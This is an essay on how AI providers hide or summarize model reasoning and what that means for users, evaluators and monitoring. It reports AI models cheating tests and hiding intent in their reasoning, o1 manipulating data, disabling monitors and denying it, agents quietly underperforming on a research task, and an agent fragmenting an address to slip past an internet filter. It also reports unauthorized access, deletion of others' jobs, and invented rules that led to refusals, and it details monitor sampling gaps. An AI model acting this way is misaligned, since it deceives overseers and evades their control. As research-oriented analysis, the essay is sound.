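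The original session had used a tool that trims the history without a model. To compare methods, Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from the moment before compaction. Without compaction, the agent carried out its plan in all 15 runs. With the default method, in which the model writes a summary, it did so in 13 of 35. Of those 35 summaries, 26 described the solution as impossible, without qualification. The summarizing model had not seen the agent's reasoning, which contained the decision, and it reported an open investigation as a negative finding. Some agents then treated this finding as their own work. One wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that there was no official way to intercept the copied text.

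The agent carried out its plan in 24 of 35 runs with a method that kept all of its visible messages word for word and let it search the old history. Woolford developed that method himself, and the study covers only one session, which the researchers chose because it had gone wrong. It is also unclear whether the false verdict decided the outcome, since several agents found the solution despite receiving a strongly negative summary.

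In the original session, the simulated user objected to the report, and the agent found the hook again in its next turn.

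## What is lost between a model's reasoning and the summary users see

The agent in that session had recorded a working solution in its reasoning, so a user who could read the reasoning would have known the report was wrong. But the largest commercial providers show users only a summary of it or, by default on many current models, nothing.

The practice of showing users a summary of a model's reasoning dates from September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced that users would see a model-written summary instead of the chain of thought. At first, programmers who used o1 through the API paid for the reasoning but didn't receive even a summary. Anthropic displayed the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 but switched to summaries with Claude 4 a few months later. Google provides "thought summaries" with its Gemini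 models.

### What current models display

Anthropic's newest models return an empty field by default where the reasoning would appear. Programmers can request a summary, but a user who asks the model to write out its reasoning in the answer may get a refusal. OpenAI and Google also return summaries only on request.

| Models | Default | On request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | Summary | No text |
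| Newer Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | No text | Summary, or progress updates only |
| OpenAI's reasoning models, including GPT-6.2 | No text | Summary |
| Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 | No text | Summary |

These defaults apply to programmers. A company that builds an app can request the summaries and show them to its users, as OpenAI did with o1 in ChatGPT. All three providers charge for the full reasoning, whatever they display. Customers can't check the bill against the text they receive, because its token count doesn't match the number of tokens billed.

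A requested summary is sometimes empty. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, developers reported that the summary field was often empty, especially just before the model called a tool. One guessed that the reasoning had been too short to summarize. These are anecdotes about older models, but a missing summary matters at that point because an agent acts through its tool calls. Google's Japanese-language guide *Gemini の思考* also says that summaries can be empty, for example when a thought is an image.

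The progress updates in the table are notes that recent Claude models can write between tool calls, describing what they have found and what they will do next. The user receives a summary of each note, normally a sentence or two, while the model gets the full note back with the next request. A program that asks for all summaries can't tell the summarized notes from the summarized reasoning. The models also write fewer notes during long chains of tool calls, when the user has the most to keep track of.

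### Why providers hide the reasoning

Providers cite misuse as one reason for showing users a summary instead of the full reasoning. A model that is about to refuse a dangerous request may first write out some of the dangerous details. OpenAI did not want to show users "an unaligned chain of thought", and Anthropic describes its summaries as a way to prevent misuse. Willison objected in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* because, as a developer who builds on such models, he needs interpretability, a way to see how a model reached its output. The risk of misuse is a reason to remove hazardous passages, but providers also condense reasoning that has none. The shop owner gets a 60-word summary of 5,000 words of harmless reasoning about her two loans.

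Providers also want to stop competitors from copying their models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's output, and the step-by-step reasoning is especially useful for this. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives distillation as the reason for encrypting the reasoning, and adds that a copy can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks. In 2024, OpenAI listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons for hiding the reasoning. Preventing copying is a sound reason not to publish the text, but it doesn't apply to every reader. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that outside testers could work with sensitive material in isolated environments.

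Third, hiding the text makes it easier to leave it untrained. If users saw the raw reasoning, a company would have to train it to be polite and comply with its policies, and the reasoning might then stop revealing what the model intends to do. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) tested this risk on coding agents that had to make a set of tests pass. Many cheated, and their reasoning often included an explicit plan, such as skipping every test. GPT-4o monitored the reasoning and caught them. The team then penalized agents during training whenever their reasoning triggered the monitor. The agents cheated less, but the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating.

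In that experiment the monitor read the agent's reasoning but not its code, so the agent could cheat openly in the code as long as its reasoning looked innocent. A monitor with access to both would probably have caught more. OpenAI advised against strong training pressure on the reasoning and suggested using a separate summarizer if users need something to read.

The experiment supports using a separate summarizer, but it gives weaker support for withholding the original reasoning. A company can avoid training the reasoning and still give it to people who ask. OpenAI does this with gpt-oss, whose models anyone can download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers not to show the raw text to end users, but notes that the text may help researchers. A defender of withholding the reasoning could reply that millions of readers would complain about what they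 saw, which would tempt the company to train the reasoning after all.

OpenAI trained o1's summarizer not to produce disallowed content, according to the model's system card, the safety report published with it (OpenAI, 2024). The reasoning itself does not get this training, so users read a version that the company has shaped for them.

### From what influenced the model to what it writes down

Some influences on an answer may never reach the reasoning text, like the shop owner's remark about her brother-in-law. Researchers measure this loss with planted hints:

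1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. They ask again, with a hint in the prompt that points to a particular option.
3. If the model switches to that option, they conclude that it used the hint.
4. They check whether the reasoning text mentions the hint.

One way to measure reasoning faithfulness is to add a hint to a question and calculate the share of switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Anthropic ran this test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Some hints were innocuous, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored option A. In others, the model read that it had gained unauthorized access to the answer and could decide whether to use it.

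On average, Claude mentioned the hints it used 25 percent of the time and R1 39 percent. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for R1. The reasoning that left out the hint was on average considerably longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

Anthropic's researchers trained Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, expecting it to disclose more in its reasoning as it came to depend on that reasoning more. Disclosure rose at first but levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on another. In another experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do so in over 99 percent of cases, but in most test setups they mentioned the hint less than 2 percent of the time. They often invented a justification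 instead. For example, a model asked which of four things increases cancer risk, and given a hint pointing to fish, might argue at length that fish does.

These questions were easy enough for a model to answer without reasoning, especially with a hint. On a harder task, the model may have to write down whatever it relies on. The results show that reasoning text can omit a decisive influence, but they do not establish 25 percent as a general disclosure rate.

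Newer tests give higher figures, though they measure something slightly different. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) summarizes Young's earlier study of 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Even for the type of hint the models disclosed least, a judging model that read their full reasoning counted 54 percent of cases as faithful. When Young instead searched the reasoning for telltale keywords, he found them in 87.5 percent of cases. In another study, he found that the choice of classifier alone could change the measured rate by up to 30 percentage points. The rise since 2025 may therefore reflect better models, different models or more lenient measurement.

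Safety tests also provide evidence, beyond planted hints, of influences that models leave out of their written reasoning. A model may behave better because it suspects it is being tested. According to Apollo Research, when Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of this suspicion in 6.5 percent of cases where the model had written nothing about it. The suspicion appeared in the reasoning text in only 0.8 percent of cases. A newer Anthropic technique, which translates internal activity into words, detected unwritten suspicion 16 percent of the time. The gap between the two internal measurements shows that such readings are still uncertain, but both are many times higher than the written rate.

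The text of a model's reasoning affects what the model does. Apollo Research and OpenAI jointly edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 during tests for covert misbehavior. Deleting passages about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. A summary that omitted those passages would have hidden text that affected the model's behavior.

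### From reasoning text to the answer

Many people read only the answer, so they miss anything the reasoning disclosed that the answer leaves out. OpenAI said in 2024 that it partly makes up for hiding o1's reasoning by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from it in the answer. Young tested how often open models that mention a planted hint in their reasoning also mention it in the answer. He gave 12 models 498 questions with six types of hint and kept the 10,506 responses in which the model chose the wrong option suggested by the hint. He searched the reasoning and the answer separately for keywords such as "professor" or "leaked".

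| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In more than half of all cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint and the answer did not. When the reasoning mentioned the hint, the answer left it out 63 percent of the time. The answer almost never mentioned a hint that the reasoning had left out, so someone who has read the reasoning learns little more about the hint from the answer.

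The loss depended on the type of hint. When the hint gave a professor's opinion, 59 percent of cases mentioned it in both the reasoning and the answer. When it was supposedly stolen or leaked information, 63 percent mentioned it only in the reasoning, and when it was the model's own earlier answer, 72 percent did. Young suggests that training is responsible. If rewards depend only on whether the answer is correct, a model may learn to leave out of the answer an influence that would look suspicious there, while still using it in the reasoning. He did not test this explanation.

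The share of cases in which the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer ranged from 20 percent for Qwen3.5-27B to 95 percent for Step-3.5-Flash, although truncated output may have raised the second figure a little. The hint appeared in none of the 819 answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. That could reflect concealment or simply short answers, since a one-letter answer leaves out all of the reasoning.

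Keyword matching can miss a paraphrase such as "the person asking seems knowledgeable". It can also falsely detect a hint, because the keywords include "source", "sequence" and "pattern", which might well appear in reasoning about a biology question. False matches are much more likely in reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens than in a short answer, so some of the gap may be an artifact. A match also doesn't prove that the model admitted relying on the hint. A model can mention the professor, claim to set the opinion aside, and choose the professor's option anyway.

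Young also counted a response as influenced if it matched the hinted wrong option, without requiring that the model had answered differently before. Some of these responses must be ordinary mistakes that happened to match. The least effective hint, a visual pattern, had only 186 matches in about 6,000 responses. If chance produces about as many matches for every type of hint, it accounts for at most 186 per type. That is too few to explain most of the roughly 550 cases in which a hint contained stolen or leaked information and neither text mentioned the hint.

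The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compared conclusions instead of influences and found much closer agreement. In its honesty tests, the conclusion in a coding model's reasoning matched the model's final statement in about 98 percent of tasks. This is compatible with Young's result because a model can reach the hinted option in its reasoning and give the same option in its answer, yet mention the hint only in the reasoning.

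A model's reasoning doesn't always make its conclusion clear. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), raters read a model's reasoning and predicted whether it would end in honest or deceptive advice. They were right about 97 percent of the time when the advice was honest but only 53 percent when it was deceptive, which is no better than guessing. The reasoning ran to nearly 1,000 words, and the model was highly confident in its recommendations. If raters couldn't predict deceptive advice from the full reasoning, users probably couldn't predict it from an accurate summary.

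### From reasoning text to its summary

There is very little published evidence on how often real summaries drop a caveat like the guessed fee in the two-loan example, mainly because only the providers routinely have both the full reasoning and the summary. Anthropic says in its guide that summarization "preserves the key ideas" of the reasoning, but gives no measurement there.

OpenAI published a test of its summarizer in the system card for o1. It gave o1-preview, an early version of the model, a standard set of requests for disallowed content. In 0.06 percent of cases, the summary contained disallowed content but the answer did not. OpenAI also checked the summaries for passages copied improperly from the training data and found none.

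Both checks look for unwanted additions, so a blank summary would pass them. OpenAI compared the summary with the answer, not with the reasoning, so the 0.06 percent isn't a rate of unsupported claims. The summarizer might have invented a dangerous detail in a summary or copied it from the reasoning.

Another part of the same system card shows what an omission could cost. OpenAI had GPT-4o read o1's reasoning and answers for about 100,000 artificial prompts and look for deception. It flagged 180 responses:

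- In 43, the model made up information, and the reasoning gave evidence that it knew. This happened mainly when users asked for references that it could not look up.
- In 91, the model imagined a rule that didn't exist and withheld information because of it. One user wanted a study plan for an application to a Chinese university. The reasoning likened this to academic "doping", and the user received only a one-line refusal.
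- The other 46 were mostly harmless.

If the summaries had mentioned that the references were invented and the rule imagined, the user would have known not to cite the references, and the applicant could have disputed the rule. OpenAI had the reasoning behind all 180 responses, so it could have checked how many of their summaries included the crucial fact. The card's section on summaries covers only disallowed content and copied training data.

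Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that commercial models' reasoning was more detailed than the summaries their providers display. This difference in detail is not by itself evidence of omissions.

There is still reason to expect omissions, because Anthropic and Google can both send the summary in installments while the model is reasoning. The summarizer may therefore have to describe early steps before anyone knows which will matter. A 2 percent fee assumed near the beginning could look minor at that point, even though the final recommendation depends on it. Google can also return a single summary at the end, and comparing the two versions for the same question would show whether the timing makes a difference.

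Readers may also mistake the summary for the reasoning. OpenAI gives programmers a sample summary for a question about the capital of France. It runs to more than 70 words and is written in the first person, as if the model were thinking aloud, with a remark about possibly adding a hint of the city's charm. The answer is a plain sentence naming Paris. A reader can't tell from the sample's wording that it is a condensed version.

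Planted hints would offer a direct way to measure the loss. A provider could collect cases in which the reasoning mentions the hint and count how many summaries mention it too. Without that figure, a summary that doesn't mention a hint is hard to interpret. Suppose a hint influences 100 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 39, as R1's did on average. No provider's actual figure is available for the summaries, so assume the summarizer keeps two-thirds of those mentions. The hint would then appear in 26 summaries. Of the other 74, 61 would lack it because the reasoning never mentioned it, and 13 because the summarizer left it out. Someone who has only the summaries couldn't distinguish these cases, and so couldn't tell whether to fix the model or the summarizer.

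### What outside evaluators can read

Outside evaluators test models for dangerous behavior, often before release, and they need a model's reasoning to judge its intent. If an agent alters a data file, its actions alone may not show whether it made a mistake or followed a plan.

Apollo Research had no access to o1's hidden reasoning when it tested the model in 2024, so it prompted o1 to give short summaries of its reasoning. In the test scenarios, the testers told o1 to pursue a goal at all costs, and o1 then discovered that its developers wanted something else. It secretly manipulated data in 19 percent of cases and tried to switch off a monitoring mechanism in 5 percent.

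The model under investigation wrote those summaries, which makes them weaker evidence than a summary by a separate model. In follow-up interviews, the testers confronted o1 about its misconduct, and it denied what it had done or invented an explanation in 99 percent of cases. A harmless summary from such a model is therefore weak evidence that it had no plan to deceive, though a summary that describes such a plan is strong evidence of one.

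Testers without a special agreement may no longer be able to use the same approach. On several recent Claude models, Anthropic may refuse requests to reproduce the internal reasoning in the answer, under a refusal category created for such requests. The rule protects against copying, but the guide makes no general exception for research.

Access has improved for some evaluators since 2024. Apollo Research now works with all the leading developers on tests before release, and its experiment with o3 required permission to edit the model's reasoning as well as read it. But each developer decides what access, if any, to grant. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, adequate access for a developer's in-house evaluators includes the reasoning text. Apollo wants outside evaluators to get whatever access the in-house team had, with the raw reasoning as a minimum. Apollo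 has an interest in wider access because its business is testing models, but the example of test awareness supports its case.

Several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, have speculated in their reasoning that they were being tested. Evaluators need to know this, because good behavior in a test is weaker evidence if the model recognized the test. But the remark doesn't help solve the task, so a summarizer that keeps the main steps of a solution could easily drop it, and evaluators who saw only the summary would then put too much trust in the result.

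Researchers who have no agreement with a provider mostly study open-weight models, as Young did. Their results may not carry over to the commercial models that most people use, since the 12 models Young studied differed from one another by as much as 75 percentage points. A provider could settle the question for its own models by running Young's comparison internally and including the reasoning summary along with the reasoning and the answer.

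Even full access to a model's written reasoning would leave out whatever the model never wrote down, so Apollo Research also asks for access to activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it produces each word. In the tests of Claude Mythos Preview, most of the signs that the model suspected a test were found only in its activations.

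## Summaries used to monitor deployed AI systems

A developer that monitors its own deployed models has far more text than its staff could read, whereas outside evaluators often can't get the text they need. In October 2024 Anthropic began letting customers have Claude operate a computer, for example to click buttons on websites. In February 2025 Sumers and colleagues described how the company uses two layers of summaries to monitor this feature for misuse.

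### From single interactions to a report on each user

In the first layer, a model reads one interaction, meaning everything sent to Claude in a request and Claude's response. An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. The model condenses it to a few hundred tokens in a fixed format that covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world and which languages appeared. Condensing 200,000 tokens to 400 would be a 500-to-1 reduction, about a hundred times the ratio in the first layer of OpenAI's book experiment.

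In the second layer, a model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report. The model breaks down the user's activity by type, analyzes possible harms and assigns a harm rating, using tiers and examples from its instructions. It also cites representative interactions. The rating helps staff decide which reports to read, and they use the citations to choose which original interactions to open. If they confirm a violation, Anthropic can warn or ban the user.

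The second layer can reveal harm that no single interaction shows. A customer who asks Claude to click a button on a web page could be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Suppose an account has 300 such interactions, and each summary records the page's address and that Claude clicked an advertisement and left. A model that reads all 300 summaries finds advertisements on unrelated sites and no sign of anyone fixing a bug, so website testing is no longer a plausible explanation.

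The usual safeguard, a classifier that gives each interaction a harm score, would probably miss this. If every click scores 5 out of 100, the account's average is also 5. The score omits the addresses and the kind of button, which make up the pattern.

The data-processing inequality still holds, since the report contains nothing about the account's activity that was not in the 300 interactions. But at 200,000 tokens each, the interactions would total 60 million tokens, too many for a model to read at once. The summaries omit most of the text, but they total only 120,000 tokens, so a model can read them together and compare the interactions.

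According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's own report, attackers have also used compromised accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. The company is therefore moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, although some customers want it to keep none. Comparisons across requests, with or without summaries, can include only stored requests.

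The second layer also depends on the first to keep details that seem trivial. If the 300 summaries recorded only that the user had tested a web page, the report would describe the user as a diligent tester.

Sumers and colleagues also instruct the model to flag obvious harms that its list does not describe, which led it to flag attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives. Excluding activity by known testers, the worst behavior they found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. This finding is less reassuring if the summaries miss a lot of harmful behavior.

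### How Anthropic checked the summaries

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared first-layer summaries with the original interactions, some from real customers and some from colleagues playing attackers. They judged whether each summary was accurate and whether it was complete, answering "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No" to each question. They rated 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98 percent complete enough.

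"Mostly" counted as a pass, so these figures include summaries with minor faults. A minor fault in one summary can matter more in the layer above. For example, a rater looking at a single harmless click might reasonably treat a missing page address as minor, but that address is necessary in the report on a click farm. The raters worked for the company that built the system, and Sumers and colleagues do not give the number of summaries.

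Even so, the completeness figure is far better than the results for novels, where Kim and colleagues' readers reported that 33 to 65 percent of summaries omitted key events. But the tasks differ greatly, because raters of computer-use summaries only had to decide whether a summary contained what was needed to judge harm, while readers of novels had to judge an entire plot.

If 98 percent of summaries have no major gaps, about six of the summaries behind a report on 300 interactions would have them. Those gaps would hardly matter for detecting a click farm, because its pattern repeats hundreds of times. But if only one of the 300 interactions is harmful, its summary has a 1 in 50 chance of a major gap, assuming that summaries of harmful interactions are as good as the rest. The second layer then condenses that summary further. A user with something to hide might also try to mislead the summarizer,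 and Sumers and colleagues kept its exact instructions secret to make such attacks harder.

The second layer was harder to check because its reports contain inferences about a user's overall behavior. A reviewer read the report first and, if they agreed that it pointed to a possible violation, then read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues call the reports "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns", but give no figure.

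They also measured the precision and recall of the harm ratings against the reviewers' judgments. Recall is the share of harmful accounts that the rating caught. But when an account's report looked harmless, reviewers apparently checked nothing beyond the report. Reviewers would also miss any harm that the report omitted, so the measured recall could be perfect while real violations went uncounted.

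### What a random sample can find

Reviewers can use the citations in a model-written report to catch a false alarm, but not a harm that the model missed, because the same model selected the citations. Suppose a report describes an account's 300 interactions as price comparisons and cites five of them, but 30 others produced fake product reviews. A reviewer who opens the five citations will find price comparisons and conclude that the report is accurate.

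If the reviewer also reads 20 interactions chosen at random, they have an 89 percent chance of seeing at least one fake review. If only one of the 300 interactions is harmful, the chance of seeing it is 7 percent.

A random sample can also put an upper limit on the rate of missed harm. If a reviewer reads 300 interactions drawn at random from all the accounts that the system rated harmless and finds no missed harm, the true rate is probably below 1 percent (the usual 95 percent confidence limit). But 1 percent of a million interactions is still 10,000. This kind of sampling also doesn't work for click farms, because 300 clicks from 300 different accounts would all look innocent. To detect a click farm, the reviewer has to draw many interactions from the same account.

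A random sample would almost never include rare harms. The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends regularly feeding known violations into a monitoring system to see whether it reports them, which lets testers measure omissions of such harms. Testers can plant only the harms they have thought of, so random sampling is still needed.

A sample also has to come from the raw traffic. According to ai.rud.is, from May 2025 to April 2026 a setting switched off Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological risks on the traffic of roughly 50,000 people who gave feedback on its models through outside vendors. It also stopped the system from recording what the classifiers would have flagged. For eleven months, reviewers who relied on flags had nothing to read from 133 million exchanges, whether or not any involved misuse. Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the transcripts it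 had kept, and found no concerning misuse in the 62 flagged conversations that were not deliberate tests.

Privacy is the main obstacle to wider sampling. Sumers and colleagues note that human review of unflagged traffic raises privacy concerns and is impractical at the scale of modern deployments. Reviewing a modest sample solves the problem of scale, but employees still have to read the conversations of people nobody suspects, because that is where they would find a harm that a summary omitted.

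### Clio and the view across many users

Anthropic built a second system, Clio, to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. *Clio* (2024) and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later paper about extracting private information from such systems, describe its main steps:

1. A model extracts short descriptions from each conversation, such as its topic or the task, and leaves out personal details.
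2. Software groups conversations with similar descriptions into clusters.
3. A model summarizes each cluster.
4. Another model grades each cluster summary from 1 to 5 on how well it protects privacy.

Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. An analyst can start from a broad category, such as writing assistance, and work down to a narrower one, such as writing a dark comedy.

Both systems summarize single conversations and then combine the summaries. Sumers and colleagues usually combine the summaries from one user, while Clio groups summaries from many users by topic. A click farm run from a single account would stand out when summaries are combined by user. In Clio, its clicks could end up in a large cluster about website testing, alongside those of genuine testers.

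Clio also discards clusters that contain too few conversations or users. *CLIOPATRA* gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example. If 40 conversations in a million concern forging a particular medical certificate, Clio either drops them as a small cluster or merges them into a larger one, perhaps about official documents, whose summary might not mention forgery. This doesn't matter to a manager who wants to know what people do with Claude, but it removes the information an investigator looking for forgers needs. The same rule protects a patient with a rare disease from being recognized, so Clio can't lower the limit for the investigator without weakening that protection.

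The privacy grade, like OpenAI's check of o1's reasoning summaries, tests only for unwanted content, so it doesn't measure this loss. Outsiders can make some comparisons themselves, though, because the Clio paper prints conversations from the public WildChat dataset with their summaries and assigned clusters.

The summaries in the misuse monitor keep more detail about individuals than Clio's do. Anthropic therefore restricts access to them as tightly as to the original conversations, and only its Safeguards team uses the system. The team can open the original conversation when a summary is doubtful, which Clio does not allow because of its privacy protections.

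### The notes nobody read

Anthropic also has to supervise the agents that do its own research. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a chapter on failures in its safety work, one of which began with researchers who were only loosely following a group of agents.

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes in detail a case in which several Claude agents were searching for training data that would look harmless to a monitor but make a model misbehave. The agents shared a notebook and submitted their datasets to an automatic scoring program. The researchers rarely dealt with the agents directly and tracked them through the scores, the datasets and summaries.

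One agent became concerned that the task amounted to optimizing data to get past safety monitoring. It accepted that this was legitimate research, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones. It wrote this decision in the notebook, and other agents then did the same. The scores still looked normal. After three days, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found the explanation.

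The scoring program could measure how good a dataset was, but apparently not whether the agents were still trying to find a new method. A summary such as "The agents improved two techniques and scores rose" could have been true and still left out the agents' decision to stop looking for a new method, which the researchers needed to know about. The blog post does not reproduce the summaries, so one of them may have mentioned the decision without anyone noticing. Either way, the scores and summaries did not alert the researchers for three days.

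The decision had spread to several agents, so a person who read a few random notebook entries each day would probably have found it sooner. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi agrees that silent underperformance could become dangerous but blames the process more than the model. On this view, an agent that objects to a task needs to be free to refuse it openly. If an agent had sent an open refusal to the researchers, they would not have needed a summary to learn of it.

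In a test described by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), an agent had to collect data from a public web page although its rules barred it from the internet. After the system blocked its first attempt, the agent split the address into fragments to get past the filter, and its reasoning described the new request as a harmless test of the connection. Anthropic established the real purpose by translating the model's internal activity into words. A faithful summary of the agent's reasoning would have repeated the false explanation, but a summarizer that also read the agent's actions could have reported the fragmented address.

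### How much of the agents' work anyone checks

Anthropic has models that monitor its internal traffic after the fact. They read very different shares of it, according to ai.rud.is:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Output with reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other output with reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
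| High-impact tool calls by common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

A second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 agent runs a week to human reviewers. Those reviewers can judge whether an alarm was justified, but they don't see what the monitors failed to flag.

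Low sampling rates work well for behavior that persists and poorly for single events. If the system samples each request independently at 0.2 percent, the monitor has an 86 percent chance of reading at least one request in a run of 1,000. In a run of 100, the chance is 18 percent, and the request it reads may not be the harmful one. The system did not cover some agents at all. One of them deleted many jobs other than its own on a sensitive computing cluster, and people noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

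Searching a large store of transcripts afterwards can miss incidents too. In July 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. It used AI agents for the search because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, and it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. In August, while putting together transcripts for the independent evaluator METR, the company found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January.

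The total number of cases is unknown, so one missed case out of four known ones does not give a miss rate. The failure also came from a search rather than from an omission in a summary.

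## Whether readers of summaries can tell right answers from wrong ones

A reviewer at Anthropic who doubts a summary can open the original text. Most people who use a reasoning model have only its answer and perhaps a summary of its reasoning, and must decide from these whether to believe the answer. Labelers in the book experiment graded the quality of summaries, while several newer studies measure how often readers correctly judge whether an AI's answer or work is right.

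### Exam answers with and without the reasoning

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether readers can tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers recruited 125 high-school graduates online. Each judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, four correct and four wrong, to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The researchers wanted problems that participants could follow but not solve. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

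Everyone saw the problem and the model's answer. One group of 25 saw nothing else. The other four groups also received one of these texts:

- the full reasoning text
- a reasoning summary of under 250 words, written by GPT-4o-mini
- an argument for the answer, which another model wrote afterwards
- arguments for and against the answer, also written afterwards

Because half of the answers were wrong, a group's accuracy is the average of the share of right answers it accepted and the share of wrong answers it detected. The group that read the summary was 56.2 percent accurate and accepted 64.6 percent of the right answers, so it detected about 48 percent of the wrong ones (2 × 56.2 − 64.6).

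| What readers saw with the answer | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% | 60.9% | 47% |
| Reasoning summary | 56.2% | 64.6% | 48% |
| Full reasoning text | 60.4% | 76.0% | 45% |
| Argument for | 58.3% | 75.0% | 42% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 53% |

The researchers also published the share of wrong answers each group accepted, which implies detection rates within about a point of these.

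Readers who saw the full reasoning text were almost seven points more accurate than those who saw only the answer, but only because they accepted more right answers, as they caught no more of the wrong ones. Readers who saw both sides of the argument were as accurate overall as those who saw the full reasoning, and they were the only group to catch more than the 50% of wrong answers expected from random guessing.

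Most of these differences could be due to chance. Each group made about 200 judgments, so the standard error of a difference in accuracy is about 5 points, larger than the 4-point gap between the summary and the full text. Each group's detection rate comes from only about 100 judgments, so differences in detection have a standard error of about 7 points. Half of those judgments were also about the same two problems, which everyone saw. The firmest result is that readers of the full text accepted right answers 15 points more often than readers who saw only the answer, a gap of just over two standard errors.

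So the study can't show whether readers are worse at catching errors from a summary than from the full text. It also didn't test a provider's own summarizer. The summaries came from GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, with a one-sentence instruction that asked for "key events and outcomes".

### Missing steps and a feeling of understanding

Palod and colleagues print all the explanations for one problem, evaluating an integral. The model's full text gives a shortcut from memory, followed by a question about whether it always holds, a new derivation of it and the calculation line by line. The summary states the shortcut as a fact and replaces most of the calculation with "After performing the necessary calculations, we find", followed by the result.

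The answer was right in this case. But if the model had made a sign error in the missing lines, a reader of the summary could not have seen it. The argument against the answer points to this kind of error, which would have led to another of the four options. This may be one reason readers who saw both sides did better on wrong answers, although the group differences are too uncertain to confirm it.

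After each judgment, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They accepted 77 percent of the answers when they called the summary helpful and 25 percent when they didn't, but their accuracy was almost the same, at 57 and 58 percent respectively. The question came after the judgment, so some participants may have called a summary helpful only because they had already accepted the answer.

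Participants called the one-sided argument helpful most often, 83 percent of the time, although the model that wrote it had done none of the reasoning. They called the full reasoning text helpful least often, 56.5 percent of the time.

The summary did worst among people who thought they might solve the problem with more time. They were right 51.8 percent of the time with the summary and 61.7 percent with the full text. Among people who said they couldn't solve it, the figures were 57.0 and 58.9 percent. Readers with some knowledge may too readily assume that the steps a summary omits are correct, but these subgroups are small, so the evidence is weak.

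### Brief and extensive reasoning

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, found no sign that a summary persuades people less than a long text, even though it contains fewer arguments. They had 752 people act as hiring managers. Participants saw a candidate's scores for education and experience, made a decision, read the recommendation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and decided again. In the second half of the experiment, they also saw a score for personality fit, which counted more than either of the others and which they knew the AI did not have.

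In that half, participants agreed with the AI 77.3 percent of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3 percent with brief reasoning and 81.7 percent with extensive reasoning. The personality score improved their accuracy by 18.2 points without reasoning, 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 points with extensive reasoning. The gains with reasoning were smaller partly because reasoning had already modestly improved decisions in the first half, when the AI had the same information as the participants.

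Both versions were rewrites of the model's raw reasoning. For the extensive text, a model presented the reasoning as three points supporting the decision. For the brief one, it extracted a single line of argument and had to make the decision "clear and unambiguous". Both rewrites could therefore omit any doubt in the original.

In one published example, a candidate has little education and medium experience. The brief and extensive versions both give the same reason not to hire, which is that the records show a better-educated person with the same experience was rejected. Only the extensive version includes the fact that another person, with the same education as the rejected one but less experience, was hired, which makes the precedent much weaker. If other extensive texts included similar counterexamples, they did not make readers noticeably more independent.

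In the experiment, shortening a persuasive text didn't make it less persuasive. This doesn't establish whether people would agree as readily after reading thousands of words of raw reasoning, with its false starts and revisions.

### Errors that readers miss

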